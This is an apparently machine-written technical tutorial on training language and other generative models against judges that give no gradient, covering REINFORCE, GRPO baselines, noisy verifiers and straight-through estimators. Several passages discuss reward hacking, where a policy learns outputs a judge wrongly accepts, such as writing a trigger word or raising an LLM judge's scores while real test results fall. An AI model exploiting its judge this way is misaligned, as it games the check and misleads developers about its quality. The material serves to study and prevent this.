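# Training a model against a judge that gives no gradient, and keeping it from exploiting the judge

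## Judges, scores and where the gradient is lost

Developers often improve language, image and speech generators by having another program, the judge, score the model's outputs, and then adjusting the model so that the scores go up. The model in training is the policy, a probability distribution over possible outputs. Many judges return only a yes or a no, which has no derivative that ordinary neural-network training could use. Several methods can still get a training signal from such a judge, but they don't solve the separate problem of exploitation. Exploitation occurs when the score rises because the policy has moved towards outputs that the judge scores wrongly, rather than because the outputs got better. Many papers call this reward hacking.

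### Training by gradient

A neural network computes its output from an input and many adjustable numbers called parameters. To train it, developers need a score for how good the output is. The gradient of that score lists how fast the score would change if each parameter alone changed slightly. An optimiser adjusts each parameter slightly in the direction that improves the score, then the process repeats with new inputs.

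Backpropagation uses the chain rule to compute the gradient as a product of derivatives: the score with respect to the output, the output with respect to the last layer, and so on back to the first. Patel (2023) notes in *Neural Network Training and Non-Differentiable Objective Functions* that this works only if every module is differentiable, including the scoring function. One of Patel's examples of a non-differentiable scoring function is edit distance, the number of additions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one string into another. Edit distance takes only whole-number values, so it has no slope for an optimiser to follow.

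### Four kinds of judge

A toxicity classifier with a cut-off combines a neural network, which gives a text a score between 0 and 1, with a rule that rejects the text if the score is above, say, 0.5. Developers sometimes keep the network and drop the rule. In the film-review experiment of *PITA* (2025), the reward is a sentiment classifier's logit for "positive". This is the raw output before conversion into a probability, and it typically lies between −3 and +3.

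A length filter accepts replies of at most 200 words and rejects longer ones. It always counts correctly, but it can still accept a bad reply if the reply is short enough.

A maths answer checker compares the policy's final answer with a reference answer. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual kind as a large set of hand-written equivalence rules. For code, unit tests serve the same purpose, and the reward is 1 if the program passes them and 0 if it does not.

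The last kind of judge is a language model asked for a verdict. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes it as a function that takes a question, a reference answer and the policy's response, and returns YES or NO. The training program turns YES into a reward of 1 and NO into 0. Such a judge is useful because it can handle open-ended answers for which nobody could write rules.

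### Where the chain breaks

The chain of derivatives from the judge's verdict back to the policy's parameters can break when tokens are sampled, when a cut-off turns the judge's score into a verdict, or when the judge's internals are inaccessible.

The policy, a language model, computes a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) in its vocabulary and then draws one. The drawn token is discrete, so a small change in the probabilities cannot move it gradually from "cat" to "dog". For this reason *NeuroMAS* (2026), which trains several language models jointly, uses whole sampled texts and their rewards instead of backpropagating through the tokens. He and Wu (2026) prove a general version of this obstacle in *Extending Pathwise Gradients to Discrete Random Variables via Finite-Order Relaxation*. For common discrete variables, no formula for the pathwise gradient, which backpropagation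 carries from the score through the output into the policy, is exact for every differentiable scoring function.

This break in the gradient occurs even when the judge is a smooth neural network. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) describes such a reward model, fitted to human choices between texts, but still trains the policy by reinforcement learning, using sampled outputs and their scores. Image generators avoid this problem because their output is a grid of continuous numbers.

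The cut-off is at the other end of the chain. The classifier's score has a derivative, but comparing the score with 0.5 destroys it. The comparison also discards information. For example, a yes/no maths verifier gives every correct answer the same reward. *Gradients Know What Outcomes Don't* (2026) points out that GRPO, a widely used training method that compares several answers to one question, therefore cannot favour the better-reasoned correct answers. A developer who owns the classifier can remove the cut-off, but this changes the judge, because lowering a text's score from 0.3 to 0.1 now increases the reward, whereas both scores passed before.

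A closed judge may be differentiable internally, but the training program cannot access its derivatives. A commercial language model behind an API, for example, returns only text. *Monte Carlo Gradient Estimation in Machine Learning* (Mohamed, Rosca and colleagues, 2019) lists among the field's general difficulties that the cost function may be a black box whose output is all anyone can observe. Human users are the extreme case. Heidelberg University's *Taming Wild Reward Functions* discusses them alongside BLEU, a score for machine translation. Backpropagation fails with both, because users' ratings have no known formula and BLEU's public formula has no usable derivative.

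### Why the average is smooth when the verdict is not

If a rewrite lowers a text's toxicity from 0.70 to 0.69 and the cut-off is 0.5, the verdict is still "rejected". The verdict's slope is zero at every score except 0.5, where the verdict jumps and the slope is undefined. Backpropagation multiplies by this zero slope, so the gradient is zero for everything before the cut-off.

Training, however, does not need the slope of one verdict. It needs the slope of the policy's expected score, the average verdict over everything the policy might write:

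expected score = Σ π(y) · J(y), summed over all outputs y

Here π(y) is the probability that the policy writes y, and J(y) is the judge's score for it. J(y) is a fixed number for any given text, so it doesn't matter how sharply J changes from one text to the next. The parameters affect the expected score only through π(y), which in a neural network changes smoothly with them. Take a policy with two possible replies, a polite one that the judge scores 1 and an insulting one that it scores 0, and let p = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)) be the probability of the polite one. The expected score is then p, and we can calculate its slope in θ, p(1 − p), without knowing how the judge works inside. At p = 0.2 the slope is 0.16.

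*Do Differentiable Simulators Give Better Policy Gradients?* (Suh, Simchowitz and colleagues, 2022) gives the continuous version. The output is a parameter θ plus Gaussian noise, and the score is 1 if the sum is at least zero and 0 otherwise. With θ = −1 and noise of standard deviation 1, about 16% of samples pass. Raising θ slightly increases the pass rate, at 0.242 per unit of θ. Yet the derivative at each sample is zero, because a sample practically never lands exactly on zero, so averaging the derivatives gives zero however many samples there are. *Gradient Estimation Using Stochastic Computation Graphs* (Schulman, Heess and colleagues, 2015) states that exchanging the derivative and the average is valid only where the score is a continuous function of the parameters, which a step function is not.

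An obvious fix is to smooth the step, as *The Elements of Differentiable Programming* (2024) does by replacing comparisons with a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1 with adjustable steepness. If the acceptance score is a sigmoid of (0.5 − toxicity)/0.01, the curve is close to the real cut-off, but its steepness falls from 25 at the edge to about 0.0000002 at a toxicity of 0.7, so a text that far away still gets almost no gradient. Steep curves like this also make gradient estimates from small batches misleading. Onoda, Parmas and colleagues (2026) show in *Does "Do Differentiable Simulators Give Better Policy Gradients?" Give Better Policy Gradients?* that the few samples near the edge carry enormous gradients, and that a small batch often contains none of them, so the estimate looks steady but is badly wrong.

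### The judge, its imitation and what people wanted

Rounding off the cut-off produces a second function beside the judge, and it helps to keep three quantities apart. J is the judge's score. S is the score of a surrogate, a differentiable function that developers train or write to imitate the judge. Q is the intended quality, what the people who chose the judge want from the output. If all three use the same scale, then for any output

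S − Q = (S − J) + (J − Q)

The first bracket is surrogate error and the second is judge error. Replacing the hard toxicity cut-off with a sigmoid of (0.5 − toxicity)/0.1 introduces surrogate error. A text with toxicity 0.52 then gets S = 0.45, while the judge gives it 0. An answer checker makes a judge error if it rejects "180 minutes" because the reference answer is "3 hours", so that J is 0 and Q is 1.

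Making the surrogate imitate the judge better shrinks only the first bracket. Patel's dissertation assumes that the evaluation metric captures what the user wants, so J equals Q and surrogate error is the only error left to study. That assumption is reasonable for reading words in photographs, but much less so in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, where human judgement defines the task and the policy trains on a learned approximation of that judgement.

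It also matters whether a judge wrongly rejects good answers or wrongly accepts bad ones. Huang and colleagues tested three rule-based maths checkers on answers from a strong reasoning model. When a checker accepted an answer, it was right more than 99% of the time, but on average the checkers recognised only 86% of the correct answers, and only 78% on the hardest dataset. Some correct answers are rejected over trivial differences. *TinyV* (2025) lists a case where the answer "f(x)=2x" differs from the reference "f(x) = 2 x" only in its spaces. Wrong rejections waste good answers and slow training. But a model can exploit a judge only if the judge has a blind spot, a kind of bad output that it accepts or scores highly. Language-model judges wrongly accept answers more often than rule-based checkers do. In the comparisons of *Hybrid Reinforcement* (2025), OpenAI's o3 gave credit for answers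 that contained only part of the correct set, while the strict rules rejected them.

### Bias and variance

Since nobody can sum over every possible text, training programs estimate the gradient of the expected score from a sample of outputs. An estimator's bias is the difference between its average over many repetitions and the true gradient, and is zero if the estimator is unbiased. Its variance measures how far single estimates scatter around that average. The mean squared error is the squared bias plus the variance.

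The step example shows why bias and variance both matter. The true slope there is 0.242. The pathwise estimate is always 0, so it has no variance, but its bias gives it a squared error of 0.059 at any sample size. A score-function estimate, which uses only sampled outputs, their scores and their log-probabilities, is correct on average but has a variance of 0.34 with one sample. The pathwise estimate therefore has the smaller expected squared error with one sample. From six samples on, the score-function estimate has the smaller error, which keeps shrinking as samples are added.

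"Unbiased" always refers to a particular objective. Onoda and colleagues, who work on simulated robots, say that their estimators are unbiased for the objective inside the simulation, and that the gap between simulation and reality is a separate concern. Likewise, with a judge, an unbiased estimate of the gradient of J can still point away from Q. The guarantee also has conditions. *GradAlign* (2026) proves that the policy gradient with yes/no rewards is unbiased for the gradient of expected accuracy, provided the samples come from the current policy and the training leaves out several common additions, including the KL penalty.

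### The KL penalty

The KL penalty is a cost for moving the policy away from the model it started as. Uehara, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Reinforcement Learning-Based Fine-Tuning of Diffusion Models*, give the standard form. With π₀ for the starting model, training maximises

average of J(y) − α · KL(π‖π₀)

where KL(π‖π₀) is the average of log(π(y)/π₀(y)) over the policy's own outputs, and α sets the strength. The term is zero while the two distributions agree and grows as the policy concentrates on outputs that the starting model would rarely have produced. One common reason for holding the policy near its starting point is to keep it from losing abilities it already has.

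The best policy under this objective gives each output a probability proportional to π₀(y) · e^(J(y)/α). With a yes/no judge, this raises the probability of every accepted output relative to every rejected one by the same factor, e^(1/α). If the judge accepts 10% of the starting model's outputs, it accepts 45% of the best policy's outputs at α = 0.5 and more than 99.9% at α = 0.1. Accepted bad answers gain as much as accepted good ones because the formula depends on J, not Q.

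### Which estimators a case allows

The choice of estimator depends mostly on what the judge can supply. According to Schulman and colleagues, score-function estimators need only sampled scores and stay valid when the score is discontinuous or the output is discrete, while pathwise estimators need the judge's derivatives but usually have lower variance.

Straight-through and Gumbel-softmax methods let gradients pass through token sampling by replacing it with a smooth approximation, at least in the backward pass. *GRADE* (Nel, 2026) uses them to backpropagate from a reward into a language model. These methods don't help with a cut-off or a closed judge, which require a differentiable surrogate. A surrogate doesn't make token sampling differentiable, so developers working with text need both.

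Changing the policy's design can also help. Han, Hu and Liu (2026), in *Backpropagating Verifier Rewards Through Continuous Flow Language Models*, train a model that works on continuous vectors and converts them to tokens only at the last step. A learned critic estimates the eventual reward from the vectors, so the gradient never has to pass through that conversion.

| Case | Break | Usable estimator | Needed from the judge |
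|---|---|---|---|
| Images, differentiable reward model | None | Pathwise | Internal derivatives |
| Text, reward model or classifier score without a cut-off | Token draw | Score-function | Scores only |
| | | Straight-through or Gumbel-softmax | Internal derivatives |
| Text, developer's own classifier with a cut-off | Token draw, cut-off | Score-function | Scores only |
| | | Straight-through or Gumbel-softmax, with the cut-off smoothed | Internal derivatives of the classifier |
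| Text, length filter, answer checker or unit tests | Token draw, cut-off | Score-function | Scores only |
| | | Surrogate plus straight-through or Gumbel-softmax | Scores only, to fit the surrogate |
| Text, language-model judge behind an API | Token draw, cut-off, closed judge | Score-function | Scores only |
| | | Surrogate plus straight-through or Gumbel-softmax | Scores only, to fit the surrogate |

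## Estimating the gradient from the judge's scores alone

### The score-function identity

The expected score is the sum of π(y) · J(y) over all outputs, and only π(y) depends on the policy's parameters. The gradient is therefore

∇ expected score = Σ J(y) · ∇π(y)

To estimate this sum from sampled texts, a training program needs it in the form of an average over the policy's own outputs. Every term must then contain a factor π(y), and the derivative of a logarithm supplies it. Since ∇log π(y) = ∇π(y)/π(y), we can write π(y) · ∇log π(y) in place of ∇π(y):

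∇ expected score = Σ π(y) · J(y) · ∇log π(y) = average of J(y) · ∇log π(y)

This is the score-function identity. (The "score" in the name is the statisticians' term for ∇log π(y) and has nothing to do with the judge's score.)

In practice, the policy writes a text, the judge scores it, and the training program backpropagates from log π(y) into the parameters and multiplies the result by the score. For a language model, log π(y) is the sum of the log-probabilities of the text's tokens, which the model computes anyway. Because the judge's score is just a number in this calculation, only the policy needs a derivative, as Heidelberg University's article points out.

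This way of updating the policy from sampled outputs is called REINFORCE. With a yes/no judge, an accepted text becomes more likely, and a rejected text changes nothing because its score is 0.

### An example with one bit

Suppose the policy outputs a single bit b, which is 1 with probability p, and the score to be maximised is f(b) = (b − 0.45)². Then f(1) = 0.3025 and f(0) = 0.2025. The expected score is 0.3025p + 0.2025(1 − p), so its true slope in p is 0.3025 − 0.2025 = 0.10.

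At p = 0.5, the derivative of the log-probability is 1/p = 2 if the bit came out as 1, and −1/(1 − p) = −2 if it came out as 0. REINFORCE multiplies this derivative by the score. The last column of the table uses the score minus 0.25 instead.

| Bit drawn | Score | Derivative of log-probability | Estimate | Estimate with baseline 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3025 | 2 | 0.605 | 0.105 |
| 0 | 0.2025 | −2 | −0.405 | 0.095 |

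Without the subtraction, the two estimates still average to the true slope of 0.10, but their standard deviation is 0.505, about five times the slope, and one of them has the wrong sign. Both scores are positive, so each update makes the sampled bit more likely, whether it is a 0 or a 1. The policy learns only because the update is slightly larger for a 1.

The number subtracted is called a baseline. Subtracting it leaves the average at 0.10 and reduces the standard deviation to 0.005. Without it, a training program would have to average about 10,000 samples to get the same precision. The average doesn't change because ∇log π(y) averages to zero over the policy's outputs. The probabilities always sum to 1, so their gradients sum to zero. In the example, 2 and −2 cancel. Any baseline leaves the average unchanged as long as it doesn't depend on the output whose score it is subtracted from.

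The estimates never use the slope of f, 2(b − 0.45), which the straight-through estimator relies on.

Liu, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging Discrete and Backpropagation*, describe REINFORCE as unbiased but prone to prohibitively high variance, and they recommend the expected score as a baseline for their own, related estimators. In the example the expected score is 0.2525, and with that baseline both estimates equal exactly 0.10. Estimates from real texts agree less closely, because one verdict on a 500-token answer multiplies the gradient of all 500 tokens, including those that had no effect on the verdict.

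### Baselines from the other samples

The expected score is unknown and varies by question. The pass rate might be 90% on an easy question and 5% on a hard one. A second network can be trained to predict the expected score, but it takes less compute to sample several answers to the same question and use the average score of the others as the baseline for each. *GradInf* (Arya, Huot and colleagues, 2026) lists this leave-one-out baseline under its usual abbreviation, RLOO. The baseline introduces no bias because the other answers are sampled independently.

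An answer's advantage is its score minus the baseline. If one of eight answers passes, its advantage is 1 − 0 = 1. If six pass, each passing answer has five passes among the other seven, so its advantage is 1 − 5/7 ≈ 0.29.

GRPO subtracts the mean of the whole group, including the answer itself, and then divides by the group's standard deviation:

advantage = (score − group mean) / group standard deviation

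If a yes/no judge accepts a fraction q of the group, the standard deviation of the scores is √(q(1 − q)). This uses the population formula, which divides the sum of squared deviations by the group size. An accepted answer then has an advantage of √((1 − q)/q), and a rejected one has −√(q/(1 − q)).

| Answers accepted | Leave-one-out, accepted | Leave-one-out, rejected | GRPO, accepted | GRPO, rejected |
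|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 8 | 1.00 | −0.14 | 2.65 | −0.38 |
| 6 of 8 | 0.29 | −0.86 | 0.58 | −1.73 |

Some programs use the sample convention, which divides by seven. The advantages of accepted answers are then 2.47 and 0.54.

Including the answer's own score in the mean is harmless, because it only multiplies every leave-one-out advantage by 7/8. Dividing by the standard deviation has a larger effect, because the divisor differs between questions. It is 0.33 when one of eight answers passes and 0.50 when four do, so questions with lopsided verdicts get more weight and the result is no longer an unbiased estimate of the gradient of the average score. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of unreliable judges, mentions a variant, Dr. GRPO, that leaves out the division.

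GRPO also limits how far the policy can move on one batch of samples. It multiplies each advantage by the ratio of a token's current probability to its probability when the policy sampled it, and clips this ratio to a narrow range around 1.

If the judge gives all eight answers the same verdict, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from the group. This happens often on hard questions. A policy that passes 5% of the time fails all eight attempts in 66% of groups. Gupta and Joshi describe a method called DAPO that filters out such groups. This avoids wasted updates, but it doesn't help with a question the policy never answers correctly, because sampling never produces a correct answer to reinforce. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) analyses a mathematical model of GRPO in which learning with a perfect judge is fastest when the policy is right half the time,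 and about twelve times slower when it is right 5% of the time.

### Perturbing the parameters instead

One can also estimate the gradient without log-probabilities by changing the policy's parameters and measuring how the scores change. Finite differences change one parameter at a time, so a policy with seven billion parameters would need more than seven billion evaluations for a single gradient, whereas backpropagation computes the gradient of log π(y) for all parameters in one pass.

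Sampling noise makes this worse. Arya and colleagues point out that if the original and changed policies are sampled independently, the variance of the estimate grows without limit as the change shrinks. In the one-bit example, where the slope is 0.10, comparing single draws at p = 0.50 and p = 0.51 gives an estimate with a standard deviation of about 7. Using the same random number for both draws reduces the standard deviation to about 1, which is still far worse than REINFORCE.

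Evolution strategies change all the parameters at once, in random directions, and move the policy towards the changes that scored well. Each evaluation gives a little information about every parameter, but the number of evaluations needed for a given accuracy still grows roughly in proportion to the number of parameters, unless only a few directions affect the score. Perturbing the parameters is therefore most useful when developers tune few of them, or when they can run the policy but cannot backpropagate through it, for example because they lack memory. Gupta and Joshi write that most open reasoning models now rely on reinforcement learning with automatically checked rewards, which DeepSeek-R1 popularised in combination with GRPO.

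### When verdicts are wrong at random

All these estimators take the judge's verdicts as given, so errors in those verdicts matter. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) calls an error random if its probability depends only on whether the answer is correct, and systematic if it depends on the question or on other features of the answer. For example, a judge that accepts anything containing a certain word makes systematic errors, and a policy can learn to write that word. A policy can't learn to trigger random errors this way, because wording that doesn't change whether the answer is correct doesn't change their probability.

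Suppose the judge makes random errors, accepting 20% of wrong answers and rejecting 10% of correct ones. Wrong answers then score 0.2 on average and correct ones 0.9. Subtracting the baseline removes what these scores have in common and leaves a difference of 0.7, compared with 1 for a perfect judge. This difference, the acceptance rate of correct answers minus that of wrong ones, is called Youden's index. If it is positive, the average update still favours correct answers, but more weakly than with a perfect judge.

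Rad and colleagues tested this by training Qwen2.5-3B, a small language model, on about 10,000 Python problems with GRPO in groups of eight. They randomly flipped the unit tests' verdicts and ran each setting five times. Before training, the model solved about 12.8% of the validation problems on the first attempt.

| Wrong answers accepted | Correct answers rejected | Youden's index | Solved after training |
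|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 1.0 | 20.8% |
| 20% | 10% | 0.7 | 18.6% |
| 0% | 70% | 0.3 | 16.0% |
| 70% | 0% | 0.3 | 14.6% |
| 50% | 50% | 0.0 | 13.4% |
| 60% | 50% | −0.1 | 0.16% |

The direction of learning changes where the theory predicts. Rad and colleagues also argue that noise slows learning without changing its end point. Their runs show the slower progress, but they stopped after two passes through the data, too early to show whether the end point stays the same. Their theory makes an exception for training with a KL penalty. Noise weakens the judge's signal while the penalty pulls the policy back as strongly as before, so the policy settles at a lower accuracy.

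The two rows with an index of 0.3 suggest that wrong acceptances do more damage than wrong rejections. Similarly, in *The Illusion of Diversity* (2026), a 1.5-billion-parameter model's average accuracy under GRPO fell from 48.4% to 47.8% with 10% wrong rejections, and to 46.8% with 10% wrong acceptances. Rad and colleagues connect the difference to their formulas for late training, but those formulas imply the opposite, since convergence is faster when there are no wrong rejections. GRPO's normalisation is a likelier explanation. For a problem that the policy solves 12.8% of the time, the average advantage of correct answers exceeds that of wrong ones by about 0.75 when the judge rejects 70% of the correct answers, and by about 0.60 when it accepts 70% of the wrong ones.

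### Is an imperfect judge good enough?

Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, also trained models to write Python, with the share of unit tests passed as the reward. In their main experiment, they inverted the test results for a whole group of answers with probability p. Inverting a group reverses the sign of its advantages, so the average advantage is (1 − 2p) times the true one, or 60% of it at p = 0.2. Qwen3 8B scored within one percentage point of noise-free training at every tested p up to 0.2, about two points lower at 0.3, and substantially lower at 0.4.

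The title claims more than these results support. With only 90 validation problems and a handful of runs per setting, the 95% interval at 20% noise extends from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8. Inverting whole groups is also a mild form of noise. When Plesner and colleagues flipped 10% of the results separately for each answer, which scrambles the ranking within a group, the best scores fell by three to five points, though with only one or two runs per setting. Results with a real judge could be much worse. With a 4-billion-parameter language model as judge, the policy's score on the actual tests peaked at 0.704, against 0.900 for noise-free training, and then declined while the judge's scores kept rising. With a 30-billion-parameter judge, the peak was 0.871, though each judge had only one run.

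Tolerance to noise also varies between policies. Gupta and Joshi report a study in which Qwen2.5-7B reached 72% on a maths benchmark with the verdicts on 40% of questions flipped, compared with 76% without noise. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed with 30% flipped, although Youden's index is still 0.4 at that rate and the theory predicts only slower learning.

Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, dispute earlier claims that training tolerates bad verdicts. They re-examined a dataset of maths problems whose reference answers were supposedly all wrong and excluded 16.4% of it, mostly because those answers were correct. When they trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the remaining wrong references, it scored 9 points lower on the same benchmark than after training on clean data. It scored no better than when it was rewarded only for putting its final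 answer in a box.

They also object that random flips are a poor model of real errors. A rule-based checker with a wrong reference answer gives the same wrong verdict every time the policy repeats that answer, so the errors never average out. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) makes the same objection about unit tests, whose gaps persist for particular tasks. Plesner and colleagues acknowledge that their flips don't represent persistent blind spots, since they are redrawn each time a problem comes up. The two sides therefore disagree less than their titles suggest, and Gupta and Joshi conclude that they studied different kinds of error. Random errors mostly slow learning, while Egashira and colleagues found that systematic wrong acceptances can stop it early or reverse it.

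If the errors are random and their rates are known, developers can correct for them. With the rates from the earlier calculation, replacing each verdict v with (v − 0.2)/0.7 gives wrong answers an average of 0 and correct ones an average of 1. This adds variance, and adds more as Youden's index approaches zero. In GRPO, developers have to apply the correction after normalisation, because subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation would otherwise cancel it. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) develops this correction and a second one that needs only the rate of wrong rejections. Both improved training, and the second was more stable under heavy noise. Zhu and Kang tested the second correction on their wrong reference answers, where the errors depend on the question, and it did no better than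 plain GRPO.

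## Straight-through and Gumbel-softmax estimators

A score-function estimator gets one number from the judge for each text. If the judge is a neural network, backpropagation through it gives much more information: how the score would change with every token at every position. Liu and colleagues credit this extra information for the better results of derivative-based estimators on hard problems. Token sampling blocks the gradient, so straight-through and Gumbel-softmax estimators replace it with a smooth approximation. This biases the gradient, sometimes enough to reverse its direction.

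### A hard value forward, a smooth derivative backward

Training programs represent a drawn token as a one-hot vector D, a list with one entry per vocabulary item that is 1 for the drawn token and 0 everywhere else. The judge's first layer multiplies D by a table of embeddings (the numbers that stand for each token), so backpropagation can compute the slope of the judge's score in every entry of D. It can also compute how the policy's token probabilities π depend on the parameters θ. Only the link from π to D is missing, and the straight-through estimator fills it by treating D as if it were π:

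estimate = (slope of J in D, at the drawn token) × (slope of π in θ)

In code this takes one line:

output = D + π − stop_gradient(π)

The function stop_gradient returns its input unchanged but blocks backpropagation. In the forward pass the two π terms cancel, so the judge receives D, a real token. In the backward pass the gradient flows only through the unblocked π.

The straight-through idea goes back to the perceptron of the 1950s. *Categorical Reparameterization with Denoising Diffusion models* (Gourevitch, Durmus and colleagues, 2026) traces the modern version to a 2012 lecture by Geoffrey Hinton, in which the backward pass treats a hard threshold as the identity function. Yoshua Bengio and colleagues formalised it in 2013 and, according to Liu and colleagues, improved it by using the derivative of a smooth function such as the sigmoid or softmax instead of the identity.

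### Gumbel-softmax and its temperature

A language model's last layer gives each token a logit, and the softmax function turns these logits, written θ from here on, into probabilities proportional to e^logit. The Gumbel-max trick samples a token with exactly these probabilities while keeping the randomness separate from θ. For each token, the program draws a number u uniformly between 0 and 1, computes the Gumbel noise G = −log(−log u), and adds it to the logit. It then picks the token with the largest sum.

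Picking the largest sum is still a hard choice. Gumbel-softmax, which Eric Jang's and Chris Maddison's groups introduced, replaces it with another softmax:

soft token = softmax((θ + G)/τ)

The temperature τ controls how close the result is to a one-hot vector. Take three tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and noise of 0.2, 1.1 and −0.4. The second token has the largest sum of log-probability and noise, so it is the one sampled. The soft token is (0.35, 0.38, 0.26) at τ = 5, (0.37, 0.55, 0.08) at τ = 1, and (0.02, 0.98, 0.00) at τ = 0.1.

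The plain version passes the soft token to the judge, which must then score a blend of several tokens. The straight-through version passes the winning token to the judge and uses the soft token's derivative only in the backward pass. *Rao-Blackwellizing the Straight-Through Gumbel-Softmax Gradient Estimator* (Paulus, Maddison and Krause, 2020) explains the trade-off. The plain version gives an unbiased estimate of the blended objective's gradient, not the original objective's. The straight-through version leaves the judge's computation unchanged, but nobody has shown that it gives an unbiased estimate of any gradient.

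Lowering the temperature reduces the plain version's bias and raises its variance. The one-bit example, where the score is f(b) = (b − 0.45)² and the true slope in p is 0.10, allows an exact calculation. At p = 0.5:

| Temperature | Average estimate of the slope | Standard deviation of one estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.067 | 0.28 |
| 0.1 | 0.099 | 1.17 |
| 0.01 | 0.100 | 3.74 |

At a low temperature, the soft bit is almost always close to 0 or 1, where it barely changes with θ. Occasionally the two sums nearly tie, and the soft bit then changes very sharply with θ. At τ = 0.1, the estimate is already noisier than REINFORCE without a baseline, which had a standard deviation of 0.505.

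Temperature works differently in the plain straight-through estimator, where it only changes the softmax in the backward pass, so lowering it does not bring the estimate closer to the true gradient. When Liu and colleagues searched over temperatures, straight-through Gumbel-softmax did best at 1 or below, and plain straight-through did best at 1 or above, where a higher temperature smooths the estimate.

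### When the slope has the wrong sign

In the one-bit example, the straight-through estimator replaces the difference f(1) − f(0) with the slope of f at the drawn bit. That slope is 2(b − 0.45), which is 1.10 for a 1 and −0.90 for a 0. The average estimate is

1.10p − 0.90(1 − p) = 2p − 0.9

The true slope is 0.10 at every p. On average, the estimator is correct at p = 0.5, gives nine times the true slope at p = 0.9, and has the wrong sign when p is below 0.45. If the policy starts at p = 0.2 and tries to maximise the score, the average update lowers p towards 0, which makes the worse answer more likely. Averaging over more samples doesn't help, because the error is bias.

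Liu and colleagues explain this with a Taylor expansion. For a choice among several tokens, the true gradient depends on differences J(i) − J(j), the change in score if token i replaced the drawn token j. Straight-through estimates each difference by extending the judge's slope at j in a straight line to i. They prove that the estimator's average equals this first-order approximation. The approximation is exact if the score is linear in the one-hot vector. Otherwise it can be badly off, because a Taylor expansion is reliable only for small changes, and replacing one token with another is not a small change.

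In Gourevitch and colleagues' account of the same bias, straight-through differentiates the score of the average output instead of the average score of the outputs. The common version takes the judge's slope at one sampled output rather than at the average output. In the example, the average output is p, and its score, (p − 0.45)², has slope 2p − 0.9. Training therefore raises the score of fractional bits, which the policy can never produce.

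As a test problem, Liu and colleagues tried to minimise this score over 128 bits. The best policy outputs only zeros. Training starts near p = 0.5, where the estimated slope is positive and p correctly falls, but at p = 0.45 the average estimate reaches zero and progress stops. The expected score there is 0.2475, and the best possible is 0.2025. Straight-through did poorly in their runs, both on this problem and when they replaced the square with a power of 1.5 or 3.

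Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2019) give a more favourable theory in *Straight-Through Estimator as Projected Wasserstein Gradient Flow*. They divide the update into three steps: draw bits, shift each one slightly along the slope of f so that it is no longer exactly 0 or 1, and choose the p whose average matches that of the shifted bits. They state that this procedure converges if the steps are small enough, and that each projection moves in a direction that lowers the expected value of f. The second statement, as a general claim, conflicts with the one-bit example. There, trying to minimise f moves a policy from p = 0.2 up towards 0.45, so the procedure converges but the expected value of f rises.

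### Identical verdicts, different gradients

The Taylor error matters more for a judge than for a deliberately chosen formula, because nobody specified how the judge should behave between real texts. Suppose three judges score a single bit b as b, b² and b¹⁰. All three give 0 a score of 0 and 1 a score of 1, so each has an expected score of p, the probability that b is 1, and the true slope is 1. The judges' own slopes are 1, 2b and 10b⁹, which give average straight-through estimates of 1, 2p and 10p. At p = 0.02, these are 1, 0.04 and 0.2.

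A fourth judge, 6b² − 4b³ − b, also scores bit 0 as 0 and bit 1 as 1. Its slope is −1 at both ends, so straight-through always pushes the policy towards 0, the bit with the lower score.

Gourevitch and colleagues note that the true gradient depends only on the scores of real outputs, while these estimators also depend on the function's values between those outputs. They avoid the issue by treating the in-between values as part of the problem's definition, which is harder to do when training against a judge. The slope at a token reflects how the judge's score would change if a trace of another token's embedding were mixed in, and the judge was not trained on such inputs. Two classifiers could therefore give every text the same score and still push the policy in different directions.

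Confident classifiers have a related problem. Suppose the judge's probability is a sigmoid of 20(b − 0.5). It scores b = 0 at 0.00005 and b = 1 at 0.99995, but the slope at either end is only 0.0009, about 1,100 times too small to match the difference between the scores. Using the logit, 20(b − 0.5), removes the problem in this example because the logit is linear in b, but the policy then maximises the average logit instead of the average probability.

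Lowering the temperature removes this dependence only in plain Gumbel-softmax. As τ falls, its soft bits still pass through every value between 0 and 1 during near-ties, and the slopes at those values add up to exactly f(1) − f(0). Straight-through Gumbel-softmax uses only the slopes at 0 and 1, and its average approaches half their sum. This gives the correct value of 0.10 for the quadratic score, but 5 instead of 1 for b¹⁰.

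### ReinMax's second-order correction

Liu and colleagues' estimator, ReinMax, approximates the difference between two tokens' scores with the average of the slopes at both tokens. Wang and Bui (2026), in *Beyond ReinMax*, point out that this is the trapezoidal rule for estimating the area under a curve. Straight-through instead uses a rectangle whose height is the slope at one end.

The program has drawn only one of the two tokens, so it can't compute both slopes directly. ReinMax gets the right average by changing the weights. If ST[q] is the straight-through estimate with the softmax derivative taken at probabilities q, then

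ReinMax = 2 · ST[(π + D)/2] − ½ · ST[π]

For one bit, ReinMax divides the slope at a drawn 1 by 2p and the slope at a drawn 0 by 2(1 − p), so the two slopes get equal weight on average, regardless of how often the policy draws each value. ReinMax needs no second derivatives, and in Liu and colleagues' timings it took as long per epoch as straight-through.

The correction makes the estimator exact on average for quadratic scores. The table compares average slopes at p = 0.2.

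| Judge's score | True slope | Straight-through | ReinMax |
|---|---|---|---|
| (b − 0.45)² | 0.10 | −0.50 | 0.10 |
| b | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| b² | 1 | 0.4 | 1 |
| b¹⁰ | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| 6b² − 4b³ − b | 1 | −1 | −1 |

For b¹⁰ the higher-order method is less accurate than the simpler one. A still better rule would need more than the slopes at the two ends. Wang and Bui considered Simpson's rule, which evaluates the slope at an input halfway between two tokens, and a cubic fit, which needs the judge's second derivatives. They conclude that the trapezoidal rule is in some sense the best practical choice.

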